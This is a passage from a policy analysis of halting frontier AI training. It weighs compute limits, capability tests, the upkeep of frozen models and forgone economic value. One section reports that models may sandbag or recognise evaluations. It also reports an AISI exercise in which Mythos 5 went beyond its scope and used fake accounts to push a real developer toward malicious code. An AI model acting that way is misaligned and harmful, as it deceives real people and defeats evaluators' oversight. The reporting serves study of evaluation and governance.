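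Researchers were already debating most of these weaknesses in 2024. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objected that thresholds ignore what developers can add when a model is used and assume a stable link between compute and capability.

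Heim accepted that compute is an imperfect measure but considered it one of the best available, and published a longer defence with Leonie Koessler later in 2024. Heim's main reply was that a threshold should only trigger closer scrutiny. Once a model crosses the threshold, a government can test it and decide what to do, and other laws can deal with harm from how people use AI.

Hooker's technical objections have held up well. When she made them, reasoning models had not yet appeared, and within about a year GPT-5 had outperformed a model with more training compute. That result also weakens Heim's argument that a developer cannot easily cut compute without making a model less capable, which is true only as long as methods stay the same. But Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains most of the performance of frontier models, which supports using it to decide which models to examine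 first. Ansari finds that later writers have mostly settled on a view close to Heim's, that thresholds are useful for a first selection but inadequate alone.

However, Heim's defence does not apply to a ban. If a threshold that triggers duties misses a dangerous model, regulators can still add that model to the list, as the European Commission has the power to do. If a ban's threshold misses one, regulators cannot correct the mistake this way, because the model already exists and people may have copied it.

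### What it would take to keep a line in place

Because training methods improve, a compute limit can hold capability steady only if governments lower it every year by the same factor. If methods improve threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years and to 10²² after a little over four. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, it would have to fall to 10²² in two years.

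The limit would then be too low to enforce. A cluster small enough to stay outside the draft treaty's inspected facilities could reach it in just over a week. A training run at the original limit costs about $1 million, but one at the new limit would cost about $10,000, so the ban would cover university departments and small companies worldwide. Lowering the limit would work for a few years at most, unless something also slowed the improvement in methods.

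That is also the argument for restricting research. Barnett expects that governments will need some restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. With tight restrictions, the line could in principle stay where it was, because compute tracks capability much better when methods do not change. But research needs no large facility, and much of the progress seems to come from better data. Improving data is hard to separate from the ordinary work of adapting a model to a hospital or a law firm. The restrictions would also have to cover research done by the existing models that the halt was meant to leave in use.

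## Capability tests: could a level of ability mark the line?

A limit on compute allows more capable models each year as methods improve, but a limit on ability does not. A rule against any model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon, for example, applies however little compute the developer used. The leading AI companies already have thresholds of this kind in their own safety policies, so there is some experience of how they work.

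### What the companies have promised

A company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and commits to certain precautions if a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new pathways. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it must also reduce them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

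The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists what follows when a model reaches the High level:

| Ability | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Secure the model; add safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cyberattacks | The same, and probably add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Secure the model |

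None of these measures stops training. Only reaching the Critical level could do that, but according to the commentary, the framework does not yet specify the response to that level or describe the tests in detail.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has changed its policy more often. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model past a threshold needed stronger safeguards before release. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, provides for risk reports with external review. Nathan Calvin objected that it abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change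 as necessary for flexibility.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under the July 2026 policy, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in its models' overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from extra compute or other inputs.

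These definitions keep changing. Anthropic had reached version 3.3 of the policy by late May 2026, and the July version followed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is reasonable, since the early definitions were guesses about abilities nobody had yet seen. But the IEA, which owns no oil fields, moved its cut-off date only once in two years. A company that writes its own threshold can change it just as one of its models comes close to it.

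### Whether a test can come early enough

A regulator can refuse an oil field before it is developed, but a capability test can only be run on a model that is already at least partly trained. By the time a model shows a dangerous ability, its parameters are on a server where thieves might copy them and the company's own staff can use them. This is a serious defect in a rule meant to prevent such models from existing.

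This problem would be less serious if developers tested during training. They save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, which outsiders can examine too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tested an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But a model can still improve between a checkpoint and the end of training. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. At that rate, if a model is tested halfway through a run, the remaining doubling of compute would multiply the odds by about 1.27 (2.2 to the power 0.3) and raise a score of 50% to 56%. If it is tested after a tenth of the run, a score of 50% would rise to 69% by the end.

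Those figures come from comparing finished models on an academic exam, so they are only a rough guide to what happens within a run. They are also averages, and a dangerous ability might appear more abruptly. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale". Post-training can also add a great deal of ability with little compute, so testers would have to repeat their tests after each round of it.

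Developers can also forecast a new model's abilities from smaller or earlier models, and Anthropic's research threshold allows for this by counting progress the company expects as well as progress it observes. Zhang and colleagues' forecasts from pre-training compute mostly held up for a few months, though not in mathematics. That is accurate enough for planning a testing schedule but not for approving a large run in advance, particularly because mathematics is closer to AI research than instruction-following is.

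The remaining defence is to stop well short of the danger. MIRI's compute limit is an extreme version, forbidding models far weaker than those already in use. A narrower margin is hard to manage, as Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is long enough for a company to start and finish a 90-day training run.

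### What the tests can no longer measure

METR's own tests are less informative for the most capable models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. But the tasks were too easy to put an upper bound on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but had to base this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

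By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure". Anthropic has the same problem. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written with computer security in mind, Anthropic's models had saturated its best task-based tests. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction as a result. Its February report had rated the risk as very low, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

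A test can show that a model has an ability, but it is much worse at showing that a model lacks one, because a failure may only mean that the testers gave poor instructions or chose an unrepresentative task. A capability threshold depends on showing that a model lacks an ability, since that finding would allow the model to go ahead.

When tasks run out, evaluators can instead examine what AI does for the company that built it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with extensive access to private data. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace continued. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its research threshold. In early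 November, Anthropic told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The two positions are closer than they look, but a rule would have to draw its line in the gap between them. METR compared one year with the year before, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the two baselines may differ. Readers cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even with full access. A compute threshold avoids this kind of dispute, because open records would show whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

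### Models that recognise a test

A model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. It might then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability. OpenAI calls hiding an ability sandbagging and says it is still developing evaluations for it. Anthropic's risk report lists as limitations that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise evaluations more often, than the company believes.

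An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why the second possibility is hard to exclude. In an AISI hacking exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left its internet access on, as usual, and Anthropic's normal cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

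Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They considered two explanations, improved training and awareness of being evaluated. The newer models are safer if training is the reason, but if it is awareness, the good results are weak evidence of how the models will act elsewhere. The incident also shows that testing for dangerous abilities carries some danger itself. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

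In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also suspected that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

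The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. But if, as they argued, today's models are safe mostly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, then safety depends on knowing how capable they are, which METR has found increasingly hard to establish. This supports stopping at the present level of capability more than it supports testing each new model and carrying on.

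Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has improved the models or only taught them to score well.

### Whether existing models are already too dangerous

A policy of stopping new models but keeping existing ones assumes that the existing ones are below the danger level, and by one company's own account, some may not be. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower threshold covers weapons that already exist in some form, and the higher one covers novel weapons. This treatment is a precaution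 and does not prove that the model would help an attacker succeed. But Amodei, in the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, says that Anthropic has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people, and has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for such weapons.

The best public experiment is more reassuring, though it concerns older models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models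 ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. Specialists had expected 27% and practised forecasters 12%. But participants with AI got further through most of the procedures, and those who grew cells successfully did so about six days sooner. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.6). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

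So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because a more skilled person might get more out of the models, and models and tools have improved since. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder.

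The result reasonably supports exempting the models of mid-2025, at least for beginners and biology, but does little to support exempting those of late 2026. A date boundary would exempt the newest and most capable model along with the oldest, even though the newest has the least evidence in its favour.

Automated research raises a different worry about existing models, because they could weaken the halt itself. Cotra estimates how much Anthropic's models must be helping its researchers if they have doubled the overall pace of progress. Compute has been growing anyway, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Cotra then assumes, as a simplification, that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally:

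speed of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

To make this two to three times as fast without extra compute, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12 times.

By the same formula, if existing models make researchers ten times as productive, a halt would have to cut the compute for experiments to a tenth just to return progress in methods to its old speed. Stopping large training runs would achieve some of this, since they are experiments too, but a company could use the compute it saved for small experiments. The formula is crude and may give labour too much weight.

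Oil has a version of the same problem, because the fields already in production hold more carbon than the 1.5°C budget allows. The remedy there is to close some fields early, and each closure helps in proportion to the carbon it leaves in the ground. Danger from AI models does not add up in that way. If a hundred models could each help someone build a weapon, retiring 99 would do little good while anyone could still download the last.

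A model is easier to restrict than an oil field, though, if its developer keeps it on its own servers. The developer can add filters or limit some abilities to customers it has checked, while everyone else goes on using the model for translation or accounts. It can also withdraw the model. The nearest equivalent in energy is carbon capture, which costs much more. A developer can do none of this once it has released a model's weights. A sensible exemption would therefore depend on a model's abilities and who controls it, as well as its date, and would lose some of the simplicity that made "no new fields" easy to campaign for.

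### Letting compute trigger the test

Heim proposes using compute to choose which models to examine, then using test results to decide which can go ahead. This avoids some of the faults of each method. A developer would notify the government before a large run, outside testers would examine checkpoints at agreed intervals, and the developer would have to stop if the model reached a forbidden ability. Because harmless models could go ahead, the government could set the compute threshold for testing much lower than it could set one for a ban. A low threshold would catch more of the small, efficient models that a fixed limit starts to miss after a year or two. It would also require far more testers, and METR already lacks enough hard tasks for the few most capable models.

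The tests will often be inconclusive, so a rule has to specify who bears the burden of proof. If the government must show that a model is dangerous, training will usually continue, because current tests can seldom establish the limits of a frontier model's abilities. If the developer must show that the model is safe, few new frontier models could pass, and the rule would work much like a ban. OpenAI took the cautious side in August 2026 when it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). For the next few years, who bears this burden will probably matter more than the exact wording of any threshold.

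Putting the burden on developers would also make it simpler to decide when the limits should end. The limits on a model would end when somebody could show that it was safe enough. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would have good reason to pay for better tests, but also to favour tests that their models can pass, so the testers would have to be independent and free to publish.

Rival governments would find capability tests hard to accept. An inspector can check compute by learning how many chips ran and for how long, but checking ability requires working with the model without its safeguards and seeing much of the private evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment. MIRI's treaty would already let American and Chinese inspectors see the code for mid-sized runs. A capability rule would extend that access to the most powerful systems either country has.

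## Technical and usage records: what happens to a model that gets no successor

If a halt to frontier training held, people would have only the models that existed on the cut-off date. Unlike an ageing oil field, a model does not degrade with use, so a copy saved in 2026 will answer the same question just as well in 2031.

Everything around the model changes. The model's facts go out of date, and so does the code it learnt to write. People also discover jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, which Scher and colleagues describe as relatively easy to craft. Because the parameters are fixed, a jailbreak keeps working until somebody retrains the model or puts a filter in front of it. Users also move to better models as rivals release them. This is the fastest of these changes, but also the one that a halt would mostly stop.

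### How fast a model's knowledge goes out of date

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the newest material in its training data. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) measured what happens after that date, using 31,510 questions that language models wrote from news articles published between 2020 and 2024. The tested models answered without seeing the articles. GPT-4, whose cutoff was April 2023, got 71% of the multiple-choice questions right for 2020 and 2021, 67% for 2022, 56% for 2023 and 52% for 2024, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

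This is a harsh test, because a model has to predict anything that happened after its cutoff. But *TiEBe* (2025), which tests recall of major world events, found a similar pattern. Accuracy dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs, and most models refused to answer more often, which is at least better for users than a confident mistake.

To stay current, a model needs new data more than a bigger training run. In experiments with earlier language models, *Mind the Gap* (2021) found that large models got worse on newer text just as small ones did, and that a model trained on recent data could outperform one 60% larger without it.

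Code ages differently, because an old function often keeps working for years after a library's maintainers mark it as deprecated, meaning due for removal. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested models on code completion. They chose the deprecated function 70% to 90% of the time when the surrounding code was outdated, compared with 9% to 18% when it was up to date. The models largely followed the surrounding code, so an old model is less likely to use deprecated functions in a well-maintained project. Models do worse when a programmer asks for code that fits a particular version of a library. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a success rate of only 48% to 51% for leading models on one such test.

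### What search and retrieval restore

The remedy that takes the least compute is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so it uses none of the compute that MIRI's draft treaty allows for post-training.

When Dai and colleagues gave models the article containing the answer, accuracy approached 90%. A more realistic test gave them five earlier articles found by keyword search, which helped in many cases. Mixtral, for example, refused to answer 14% to 28% of questions without the articles and 3% to 15% with them. But accuracy still fell over time, even for most models that had the right article. Dai and colleagues think that what the models had learned about the world had also become outdated. The smaller model Llama-3-8B was sometimes less accurate with old articles than with none, so the archive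 also needs to be kept up to date.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that retrieval improved coding success by up to 13.5% on functions in the programming language Rust that the models had not seen before. Retrieval is better at supplying missing facts than at correcting old ones, because a model may fail to use the right documentation when it conflicts with what the model learnt in training.

All these tests used models that are now at least a year old. Newer ones may make better use of documents, but they will have cutoffs too.

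### Light retraining and what it costs

Developers can also briefly resume pre-training on recent text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly using web pages collected between March 2024 and June 2025. They then tested the models on the same kind of news questions as Dai and colleagues, scoring the answers from 0 to 1. Five of the six models improved on events after their original cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 and the largest was 0.09. Average scores on 13 tests of general ability changed by at most 0.01.

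The net gains are modest. For each additional question a model got right, it typically got about 0.6 wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Models that had already trained on the most data for their size generally learnt the least, so frontier models may also learn less, although the experiment did not include any.

The compute needed is small. For the 8-billion-parameter model and a carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens, the usual estimate (six times parameters times tokens) gives:

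6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The model's original training used about 15 trillion tokens and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 2,500 times as much as the update. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100 chips could finish the update in about five hours. A larger, less strictly filtered set of 40 billion tokens brought little further benefit.

The same sum for larger, imaginary models shows how such updates compare with MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP for one post-training run:

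| Model size | Tokens in the update | FLOP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 6 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.3% |
| 200 billion | 6 billion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 7% |
| 1 trillion | 6 billion | 3.6 × 10²² | 36% |
| 1 trillion | 40 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 240% |

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would lower these figures. The draft treaty would allow the trillion-parameter model's smaller update, but only with the inspectors' approval, because the update exceeds 10²² FLOP.

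A longer experiment suggests that keeping a model current takes much more compute. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens of web text from May 2013, then updated it every month until July 2024. After 330 billion tokens of updates, it predicted text from the whole period nearly as well as a series of models trained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less compute. But the updates had to include old material, because the model forgot earlier years when it was trained only on new pages. Öncel and colleagues repeated old material without planning to, since 60% to 70% of the web addresses in their data had appeared in earlier collections.

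Each monthly update in the longer experiment used about 2.7% as many tokens as the initial training. For a model like gpt-oss-120B, which took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 2.7% is about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly over MIRI's limit. This probably overstates the compute an update needs, because the experiment's initial training was short by today's standards and the amount of news in a month does not depend on how long a model originally trained.

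Post-training may be a bigger obstacle. Öncel and colleagues recommend updating the base model first, which means repeating its post-training. This takes little compute for a small model. But if a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train, post-training with even 1% as much compute would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 30 times the limit. A developer could instead train a small set of add-on parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. This worked as well as full retraining in the paper's tests, but those tests used base models, not finished assistants.

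The draft treaty therefore allows enough compute to update most models with newer information, but perhaps not enough to repeat the reinforcement learning used to train the largest ones.

### How quickly users move to newer models

Models seem to age much faster when measured by use. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where a customer can change models by editing one line of code. After its launch period, a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and had about 4% of it left a year later. Newer models from other companies took roughly four fifths of the lost share.

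Older models lost share as many new customers chose newer ones, but they kept much of their business. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than it had after launch. Under another definition of "frontier", the drop was 39%.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu explain the loss of share with a formula:

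yearly rate of decline = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the model's own share, and g is how fast the capability of the models in use is growing. In programming, θ is 3.03 and g is 1.04 a year, so a model with a small share should lose about 6% of that share each week; the measured loss was about 8%. Across twelve kinds of use, the formula was close to correct on average.

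If g falls to zero, the predicted decline does too. An oil field's output falls whether or not anyone drills elsewhere, but a model loses its share mainly because somebody releases a better one. In a worldwide halt, users would finish moving to the best existing models and then have much less reason to switch. Some decline would continue, because improved methods would still allow better small models. If the halt covered only some countries, the decline could continue almost as fast as it would without a halt.

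The speed of switching varies widely between uses:

| Use | Time for a frontier model's share to halve | Effect on share of one standard deviation more capability |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks | × 21 |
| Finance | 19 weeks | × 9 |
| Legal | 22 weeks | × 5 |
| Health | 38 weeks | × 5 |
| Trivia | 37 weeks | × 1.7 |
| Translation | No measurable decline | × 6 |

The last column is calculated from θ. Programmers respond strongly to capability, as expected, since a slightly better model can finish a task that another fails. People asking trivia questions hardly respond to it. Translation is the exception to the formula, which wrongly predicted a decline. Translation users may adopt new models so slowly that a model is still gaining customers for most of its first year.

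OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch models, and its data omit large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own chat products. Companies that have tested a model carefully probably switch more slowly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions in use side by side, and suggests that a version can remain a stable choice once a customer has adjusted prompts and tests to it. That evidence comes from a single point in time, so it cannot show how long such customers stay with a version.

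Users who move to a newer model are also not necessarily moving to a more powerful one. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) recorded a shift away from DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 towards newer models, including Qwen3-32B, which is far smaller than either. Its users may have wanted lower prices or faster answers, and developers could still provide both under a limit on large training runs.

### What users did when a model disappeared

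Some users change models only because they have to. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that developers stop serving a model after a median of 16 months. By the time developers announce the shutdown date, usually about 11 months after release, the typical model has 2.5% of its peak share left.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model, to see what happens to the remaining users. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the model had shut down. Many of the applications had presumably stopped working, though reviewers could confirm a repair in only 40% of the late changes. Only 8% of developers who named a replacement switched providers. Most just changed the model's name in the code, and few mentioned testing whether the replacement did the job better.

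These developers did not need the newest model, since they kept using an older one until it was no longer available. Kim's sample does not measure how common they are, because it excludes anyone who had already switched. Together with the OpenRouter data, though, it suggests that a large group of users switches models quickly, particularly in programming, while a smaller group would have been content to keep the model they had.

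Other users move without making any decision. Databricks, a data platform that offers models from several developers, began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 19 November 2026, at the same price. In traffic records, those users appear to have adopted a newer model. Users who do choose a new model can also switch very quickly. In the coding applications that Zhang, Zhang and Xu followed, a new frontier model typically became one of the ten most-used models the same week it reached the marketplace. Some of that early use must be curiosity, because nobody can learn in a few days whether a model is better over months of work.

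People who run their own copies behave differently. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) reports a year of observations of publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. From July 2025, the most common model was a tiny one with 135 million parameters. In the later months, old versions of Ollama itself also became dominant, and nobody makes the owners install security updates.

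Replacing a model can take a lot of work. In Kim's data, applications that only send prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code, while those built on a specially trained version needed 693, because that training did not carry over. Some people also prefer a particular model. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it acknowledged the loss to users who valued it (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*).

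A halt to new training would remove one of the main reasons for retiring models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retires old models to make room for new ones. Serving old models would still cost money, and current commitments cover only short periods. Anthropic promises access to Claude Fable 5.2, one of its newest models, only until November 2027. It has also promised to preserve the parameters of retired models, so it could bring them back, but a business planning five years ahead would need a firmer guarantee or an open-weight model.

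### Three applications over five years

#### A customer-service assistant

Suppose a shop uses an assistant to answer questions about orders, prices and returns. The model never learnt most of these facts in training. The shop supplies them through retrieval and has to keep them current whether or not new frontier training halts.

Over five years, the assistant would also have to handle new kinds of product, new payment methods and new consumer laws. Yearly updates to a model of 8 billion parameters would use about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in total, which is below the level at which MIRI's treaty requires approval. The shop should test the assistant especially on recently changed policies, since a model may answer from its training data instead of the document it is given. The assistant would also face new jailbreaks. Filters would help, and ordinary software can refuse a refund above a fixed amount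 whatever a customer gets the model to write.

A more capable model might settle more complaints without human help. The shop would miss that improvement, but would only need to maintain its existing service. OpenRouter has no separate category for customer service, so its records cannot show whether such businesses currently switch models quickly.

#### A coding agent

A coding agent can run the programs it writes and use any error messages to correct them, which gives it some protection as its knowledge goes out of date. If a function no longer exists, the program fails and the agent can look up the replacement. But a deprecated function that still works may produce only a warning, and an insecure one may produce no message.

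Popular libraries could change a great deal in five years, so the agent would need frequent updates, current documentation and good examples from the project it is working on. The right mixture of training data would depend on the subject. Li and colleagues found that repeating old material made a model worse at fast-changing subjects such as the machine-learning library PyTorch but better at stable ones such as mathematics. If the agent had a trillion parameters, a yearly update on 6 billion tokens would fit within MIRI's limit, but repeating the reinforcement learning that taught it to work through long tasks might exceed it.

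With that upkeep, the agent could probably keep doing its current work in established languages, though programmers would have to check it more closely when they used newer tools. Customers might leave for a rival within months if training continued in other countries, but if it stopped everywhere, no competitor could offer a much better agent.

Security is the strongest reason to want a successor. An agent that looks for weaknesses in software has to keep up with attackers. If attackers had access to a newer frontier model, giving the agent up-to-date documentation would not be enough.

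#### A medical image reader

A model that looks for tumours in scans is usually specialised and much smaller than a frontier language model. Over five years, hospitals will buy new scanners, manufacturers will update their image-processing software, and the mix of patients may shift. Any of these changes can make a model less accurate, so the hospital would have to compare the model's findings with confirmed diagnoses and retrain it on local scans if its accuracy fell.

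Such training is cheap. Take an invented model of 300 million parameters and a million scans, each divided into 1,000 tokens. If the model goes through them all ten times:

6 × (3 × 10⁸) × 10⁶ × 1,000 × 10 = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about 1/550 of the amount at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's treaty, so the hospital's supplier could even train a new model without asking permission. If the scanners and patients stayed much the same, the existing model might not need retraining.

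By contrast, a general-purpose model that writes a full report from a scan and the patient's history would need the same kind of upkeep as the customer-service assistant, because new drugs appear and treatment guidelines change.

### Which uses need new frontier models

Frontier training is needed most for tasks that today's models still fail at and for work against opponents whose models keep improving. Retrieval can give a model a missing document, but it cannot give it the ability to run a long research project.

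Legal research, customer service and much ordinary programming mainly need upkeep, because the facts and tools change faster than the skills they require. Some narrower tasks need hardly any upkeep, such as translating everyday text between established languages or reading scans from an unchanged machine.

All these uses would still end if nobody kept the old models running.

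## Economic estimates: what a halt to frontier training would forgo

Companies will keep old models running only while those models earn more than they cost. A government considering a halt would also want to know how much more the old models could add to the economy as more people adopted them. The cost of a halt is the difference between two amounts:

value forgone = value with continued training − value with existing models alone

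Economists have estimated the value of existing AI in several ways. The value that a halt to frontier training would forgo is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what future models will be able to do.

### What existing models could still add

Anthropic published an estimate in November 2025 that suits this question because it assumes that AI never improves. The company sampled 100,000 conversations with its Claude models and had Claude judge how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and using Claude cut that time by about 80%. The time savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to 95% for compiling information from reports.

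To get from single tasks to the whole American economy, Anthropic used Hulten's theorem, a standard result for adding up many small improvements:

gain in labour productivity ≈ sum over all tasks of [share of wages × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)]

A task that takes a fifth as long contributes ln 5, or about 1.6, times its share of wages. Tasks that did not appear in the sample contribute nothing. If the economy took ten years to adopt AI fully, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, which would about double its recent growth rate. After ten years, output per hour would be almost 20% higher than without AI (1.018¹⁰ ≈ 1.195). The formula gives about the same result if 11% of all paid work becomes five times as fast.

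The estimate is probably too high, even if the technology stays fixed. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. Controlled trials, mostly of earlier models, found savings of 14% to 56%, and in some cases AI made people slower. The Decoder reported that Anthropic later cut the estimate by about half to account for how often Claude failed. When software sent Claude tasks directly, it succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45% of those over five hours. At half the original rate, the gain after ten years would be about 9%.

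Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the same theorem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and got a far smaller result. Acemoglu expected companies to find AI profitable for about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, with an average cost saving of 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.66% gain over the decade in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Its estimate assumes that savings grow over time, so it does not hold AI completely fixed.

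| Estimate | Gain after about ten years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 20% (labour productivity) | Everyone adopts AI for all the tasks in the sample; 80% less time on a typical task |
| Anthropic, revised | 9% (labour productivity) | The same, but some tasks fail |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.7% (total factor productivity) | AI is profitable for 4.6% of tasks; 14% lower cost |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% (productivity and GDP) | Gradual adoption; labour savings rise from 25% to 40% over several decades |

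Anthropic's first estimate also implies a rise in total factor productivity of 1.1% a year, or about 17 times Acemoglu's figure over the decade. Most of the gap comes from the saving on each task, and the rest from the number of tasks. Acemoglu relied on experiments with the AI of 2022 and 2023, which was much weaker. But Anthropic sells AI, and it used its own product to estimate how much time that product saved.

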